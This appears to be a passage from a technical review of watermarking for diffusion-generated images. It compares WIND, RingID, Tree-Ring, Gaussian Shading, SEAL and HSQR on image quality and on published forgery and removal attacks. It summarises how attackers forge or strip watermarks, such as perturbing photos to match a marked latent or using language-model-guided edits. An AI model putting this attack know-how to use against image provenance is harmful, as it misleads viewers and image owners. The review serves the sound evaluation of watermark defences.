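Arabi and colleagues used SSIM to measure how much WIND changes a picture. SSIM scores how similar two pictures are in structure, with 1 meaning identical. WIND without the group pattern scores 1.000 by construction, because the marked and unmarked pictures start from the same noise.

With the pattern, SSIM falls to 0.494, compared with 0.454 for RingID and 0.545 for Tree-Ring. Pixels typically differ by about 47 levels on a scale of 255. This doesn't necessarily make the picture worse, because a change to the initial noise can move objects or alter the layout without reducing quality. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt, fell only from 0.366 to 0.360.

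Arabi and colleagues also report a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 24.33 for WIND. The FID uses features from an image-recognition network to compare a set of pictures with real photographs, and lower is better. In earlier papers, Tree-Ring scored 25.93, RingID 26.13 and unmarked Stable Diffusion 25.29. Adding RingID's pattern, as WIND does, is unlikely to make pictures better than unmarked ones, so WIND's lower score probably comes from a different kind of picture. Arabi and colleagues introduce the score as a test of their inpainting method, and inpainted pictures should score well because they start out as real photographs. The FID is therefore poor evidence about the pictures WIND generates from scratch.

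Visible flaws are a more practical concern. In *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (2025), Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, including WIND co-author Niv Cohen, found distortion in RingID and WIND images that nobody had attacked. The distortion was often noticeable, especially with simple prompts. Lee and Cho also saw ring-like marks in RingID images. Ci and colleagues had already found that rings in several channels often leave such marks, which is why RingID puts them in only one.

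### Marked photographs

Average identification accuracy was 0.969 for photographs watermarked by inpainting, the same as for generated pictures. But the task was much easier because there were only 100 noises to choose from instead of 100,000. Cropping again lowered accuracy the most, to 0.88.

Inpainting also changes a photograph more than conventional watermarks do. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two pictures differ less, was 26.8 decibels, or a typical difference of about 12 levels out of 255 at each pixel. StegaStamp, which uses a neural network to add a watermark to finished pictures, reached 28.5 decibels, and three other methods reached 39 to 42.

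Arabi and colleagues justify the loss by saying that, to their knowledge, only WIND can both mark photographs and survive regeneration. ZoDiac, the earlier method that works from picture to noise, appears to do both. In Lee and Cho's tests with MS-COCO prompts, its detector caught 94% to 97% of marked pictures after three kinds of regeneration, with a 1% false positive rate.

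## What later tests of forgery and removal found

The forgers in WIND's own tests had to estimate the secret noise with a proxy model, and their estimates were poor. Jain and colleagues, including WIND co-author Niv Cohen, tried to forge the watermark without this estimate. They slightly altered ordinary photographs so that the owner's detector would invert them to the noise of a marked picture.

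### Many pictures lead back to one noise

The same initial noise gives a different picture for each prompt. The owner usually doesn't know the prompt and inverts every picture with an empty one, so all these pictures should invert to roughly the same noise. Jain and colleagues infer that a whole region of finished latents inverts to each secret noise. Any picture whose latent falls in that region will count as marked, wherever it came from.

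To check this, they made 1,000 pictures watermarked with one key and 1,000 without a watermark. A linear classifier separated the latents of the two sets perfectly. Pushing an unmarked latent across the boundary made the detector find the watermark, and pushing a marked one the other way made it miss the watermark.

That experiment uses many pictures with the same key, which WIND rarely produces. The attack needs only one marked picture and a public encoder. The attacker makes small changes to an unrelated picture until its latent is close to the marked picture's. Small changes can be enough because encoders are not smooth, so two pictures that look alike can have quite different latents. The attacker does not run a diffusion model or learn the secret noise. Keeping the weights private does little to prevent this attack, because the owner does the inversion.

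Jain and colleagues tested four watermarks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, with 200 pairs of marked and unmarked images and one attempt per pair. They always used the encoder from version 1.4, so the attacker had the owner's own encoder in the 1.4 tests and a proxy from the same family in the 2.0 tests.

| Method | Forged, SD 1.4 | Forged, SD 2.0 | Removed, SD 1.4 | Removed, SD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
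| Tree-Ring | 79–91% | 80–94% | 94–99% | 95–98% |
| RingID | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| WIND | 97.56% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian Shading | 97% | 100% | 11–70% | 12–59% |

The ranges cover three settings for how much the attack may change the picture. Some pairs probably dropped out, since 97.56% is impossible with exactly 200 pictures but matches 160 out of 164. A second version of the removal attack did hardly better against WIND, with a success rate of at most 1.09%.

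At the setting that allowed the smallest changes, the forged WIND pictures differed from the original photographs by five or six levels out of 255 at a typical pixel. Allowing larger changes did not raise the success rate, so even smaller changes might have worked. The failed removal attempts changed the pictures far more, by about 30 levels.

Jain and colleagues attribute these results to the strength of the watermark. A watermark that must distinguish many keys has to put more signal into the noise than Tree-Ring's single pattern does, which makes it easier for an attacker to copy some of the signal but harder to erase all of it.

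### How strict the test was

Jain and colleagues counted a forgery as successful if a statistical test comparing the recovered key with the marked picture's key gave a p-value below 0.05. About one unrelated picture in 20 would pass this test by chance. "Hidden in the Noise" suggests a much stricter threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.5.

How much lower depends on what the test compared, and the paper doesn't specify whether WIND's "key" was the group pattern, the full noise or both. If it was the full noise, a similarity of 0.013 would have been enough, because 5% of unrelated noises score at least that high. If it was the group pattern, the forgeries may only have led the detector to the right group, something an attacker can also do by averaging pictures.

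The group pattern may explain these results. WIND takes its patterns from RingID, and the two have exactly the same success rates in every forgery and removal test on Stable Diffusion 2.0. But this is weak evidence, because rates so close to 0% and 100% can easily match by chance.

The lenient test also makes WIND's mark look harder to remove, because a removal counted only if the p-value rose above 0.05. If the test compared full noises, a picture whose similarity had dropped from 0.89 to 0.05 would still count as marked, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would reject it. With that stricter threshold, the forgery rate would be the same or lower, and the removal rate would be the same or higher.

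The Gaussian Shading results are more informative about the noise itself because that method has no ring pattern. Jain and colleagues tested it with a threshold that allows one false alarm in a million pictures. Forgery still succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, so the attack must carry over part of the underlying noise.

That part may be small. Gaussian Shading stores each bit in the signs of 64 numbers. When two noises have cosine similarity $\rho$, a number in one has the same sign as its counterpart in the other with probability

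$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

At a similarity of 0.11, each copy of a bit is right only 53.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a vote among 64 copies still gets about 71% of the bits right, which is enough to pass Gaussian Shading's test. At a similarity of 0.5, WIND's threshold, the vote would get about 99.8% right. A forgery can therefore pass Gaussian Shading's test with a similarity far below what WIND should require.

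### Forgeries with unrelated models

*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) did not test WIND, so its evidence is indirect. However, one of its attacks closely resembles the one that *Hidden in the Noise* simulated, except that the forger gives the proxy model a different prompt.

The proxy was Stable Diffusion 2.1. The owner's model was either a version of it retrained on anime or one of three less closely related models: SDXL, PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1. PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1 also use a different type of network from the proxy.

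| Owner's model | Gaussian Shading forged | Tree-Ring forged |
|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1, retrained on anime | 98% | 90% |
| SDXL | 99.5% | 97% |
| PixArt-Σ | 93% | 88% |
| FLUX.1 | 66% | 13% |

Making several attempts per marked picture raised the rates for FLUX.1 to 88% and 35%, and the other rates to at least 99%. A second attack, which imprints the mark on an existing picture, also forged Gaussian Shading marks in at least 95% of cases on every model. Müller and colleagues found that forgery worked better when the two models encoded and decoded pictures in similar ways.

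The bit counts suggest that WIND's own forgery test may understate the risk. Arabi and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.166 with the closest proxy they could find. By the formula above, a Gaussian Shading forgery with that similarity would match about 80% of the watermark's bits. Müller and colleagues found nearly 100% between closely related versions of Stable Diffusion, which suggests a similarity much nearer to 0.5. The conversion is rough because inversion errors are probably not independent. Still, an owner whose private model is a modified public one should not rely on 0.166 as the limit of what a forger can reach.

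A stricter threshold did not solve the problem for either watermark. Some forgeries scored as well as genuinely marked pictures that Müller and colleagues had mildly altered, for example with noise or JPEG compression. A threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject those pictures. The same conflict arises for WIND's detector when regeneration has weakened the mark.

### Tying the noise to the content

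Jain and colleagues suggest a different defence, in which the watermark encodes something about what the picture shows. If a forger then moved the watermark to an unrelated picture, the two would not match. Arabi and colleagues built a watermark of this kind in *SEAL*.

SEAL first generates a preliminary picture from the customer's prompt. One network writes a caption for it, and another turns the caption into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SEAL then divides the initial noise into 1,024 patches. For each patch, it takes seven secret random directions and records which side of each one the vector falls on. A salted hash, as in WIND, turns the seven results and the patch's number into the seed for that patch of noise. SEAL generates the final picture from the assembled patches.

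To check a picture, the owner captions it, computes the noise that the caption implies, and compares this with the noise recovered by inversion. Pictures with similar captions share many patches. If the vectors of two captions are at an angle $\theta$, the chance that all seven answers agree for a given patch is

$$\left(1-\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}\right)^{7}.$$

About 137 of the 1,024 patches should agree at 45 degrees, and about eight should agree at 90 degrees, where the captions have nothing in common. The detector in the experiments required 12 patches to agree.

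Arabi and colleagues compared SEAL with WIND on two attacks. In the first, they pasted an image of a cat onto a watermarked picture, at 30% to 60% of the picture's width and height. In the second, an attacker who had the private model recovered the noise and used it to generate an unrelated picture.

| Method | AUC, pasted cat | AUC, reused noise |
|---|---|---|
| WIND, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading | 0.000 | 0.000 |
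| SEAL | 0.551 | 0.708 |
| SEAL with spatial test | 0.982 | not reported |

An AUC of 0.000 means that the detector ranked every pair in the wrong order. If it simply could not tell forgeries from genuine marked pictures, it should have scored about 0.5. A score of 0 would make sense if the forgeries were compared with unmarked pictures, because the forgeries contain the owner's noise and look more "marked" than any of them. If so, WIND accepted the forgeries every time.

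WIND was not designed to resist either attack. It checks only the noise, most of which survives when someone pastes a cat onto part of the picture. Surviving local damage helps against removal, but here it means the edited picture still carries the owner's mark. The second attack exposes the private weights, which WIND assumes are secret.

SEAL's basic test also detected the added cat little better than chance. Adding a cat turned the caption's vector by 71 degrees on average and changed 96% of the patches, but about 40 patches still matched, well above the threshold of 12. In the spatial test, the owner tries all 128 possible combinations of the seven answers for each patch. Patches under the cat match none of them, and a connected block of such patches reveals the edit.

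SEAL also resisted the attack by Jain and colleagues in all 100 pictures tested, but it is weaker against removal. Its average AUC under the six standard alterations was 0.896. Tree-Ring averaged 0.975 in its original tests, though that average also included unaltered pictures. Arabi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but expect that searching over rotations and crops, as WIND does, could reduce it. SEAL also needs an extra round of generation and captioning for each marked picture.

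### A record of past pictures

Hidden in the Noise proposed keeping a record of past generations. This record could expose a forgery even if the attacker had recovered the noise exactly, because the forged picture would not resemble anything in it.

In *SEAL*, Arabi and colleagues are less keen on a private archive, partly because it makes things awkward for an owner who wants to prove to a third party that a picture carries the mark.

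Searching the archive should be easier for WIND than for most watermarks, because the detector returns the index of the matching noise. With 100,000 noises and a million pictures, the owner would have to compare a suspect picture with only about ten archived ones. The owner would still need a rule for how much editing to allow. The comparison would also have to check for local differences, because a marked picture with a cat pasted onto it would still closely resemble its original. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Arabi and colleagues tested WIND with such an archive.

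### A way around SEAL

A forger can also pass SEAL's check by keeping the content close to the original. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic-Aware Watermarks via LLM-Guided Coherence-Preserving Semantic Injection*, used a language model to propose edits that change a detail but keep the main subject, then regenerated the picture from its recovered noise. SEAL accepted 81% of the results, compared with 7% when the new picture was unrelated.

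The 7% is close to what SEAL's formula predicts. With eight matches expected by chance, an unrelated caption should produce 12 or more about 11% of the time. The successful attack averaged 135 matches, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Gao and colleagues give 72 as the lowest count, which is far above 12, so the counts apparently leave out the 19% of attempts that failed. The average forgery would still pass if the threshold were raised to about 80 matches, the level in a worked example in the SEAL paper.

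SEAL limits what a forger can do, because the picture must keep its subject. But changing a detail can be enough to harm the owner or mislead a viewer.

Gao and colleagues also report 100% success against WIND, both for their attack and for plain regeneration. They describe using a single model for inversion and generation and name no separate proxy, so the attacker appears to have had the owner's weights. The result is therefore weak evidence about WIND with a private model. Their table also lists 100% for the attack by Jain and colleagues, but its figures for that attack on WIND, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading are identical to the ones Jain and colleagues published. They look copied, so they don't count as an independent replication.

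### Conflicting results on removal

In *SEAL*, Arabi and colleagues repeated the averaging attack with up to 5,000 pictures, and WIND held up well. Its AUC stayed at 1.000, while Tree-Ring's was about 0.24.

*DRIFT* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stronger attack removed nine diffusion watermarks, including WIND, in 98% to 100% of cases.

Bao and colleagues also report that the removal attack by Jain and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time against WIND and 95% against RingID, whereas the original tests found at most 1.09% and 1.65%. Against Gaussian Shading, the attack had a lower success rate in the new tests, at 4% compared with between 11% and 81% in the original ones. Different detection thresholds could produce this reversal, since the original test required very little evidence to count WIND's mark as present. The near-zero removal rates from 2025 are therefore weak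 evidence that WIND's mark is hard to remove.

### Cropping and rotation

Recent work on geometric changes is mainly relevant to the RingID patterns that mark WIND's groups. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking*, found that RingID's identification accuracy fell from 0.971 to 0.559 as the crop scale shrank from 0.6 to 0.3.

HSQR, the method proposed in the same paper, writes a pattern like a QR code into the centre of the noise. It kept an accuracy of 0.999 even at the tightest crop. WIND can use another watermark to identify groups, so HSQR looks like a candidate. But Yeh and colleagues found that HSQR is vulnerable to rotation, which Tree-Ring withstands better. Switching to HSQR might therefore make WIND more robust to cropping but less robust to rotation, unless the detector's search over angles makes up for it.

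In the same tests, rotating a picture by five degrees moved the recovered Tree-Ring pattern measurably away from the key, even though the pattern is circular. Yeh and colleagues conclude that inversion itself does not preserve rotations. This would affect WIND's full noise as well as its rings, but they did not test WIND.

Yeh and colleagues recommend marking finished pictures instead of the noise. Some methods of this kind are vulnerable to regeneration attacks. After one such attack in the SEAL tests, detection accuracy was 47% for HiDDeN and 5% for TrustMark, which both mark finished pictures, compared with 98% for SEAL. Those tests did not include the methods that Yeh and colleagues recommend.
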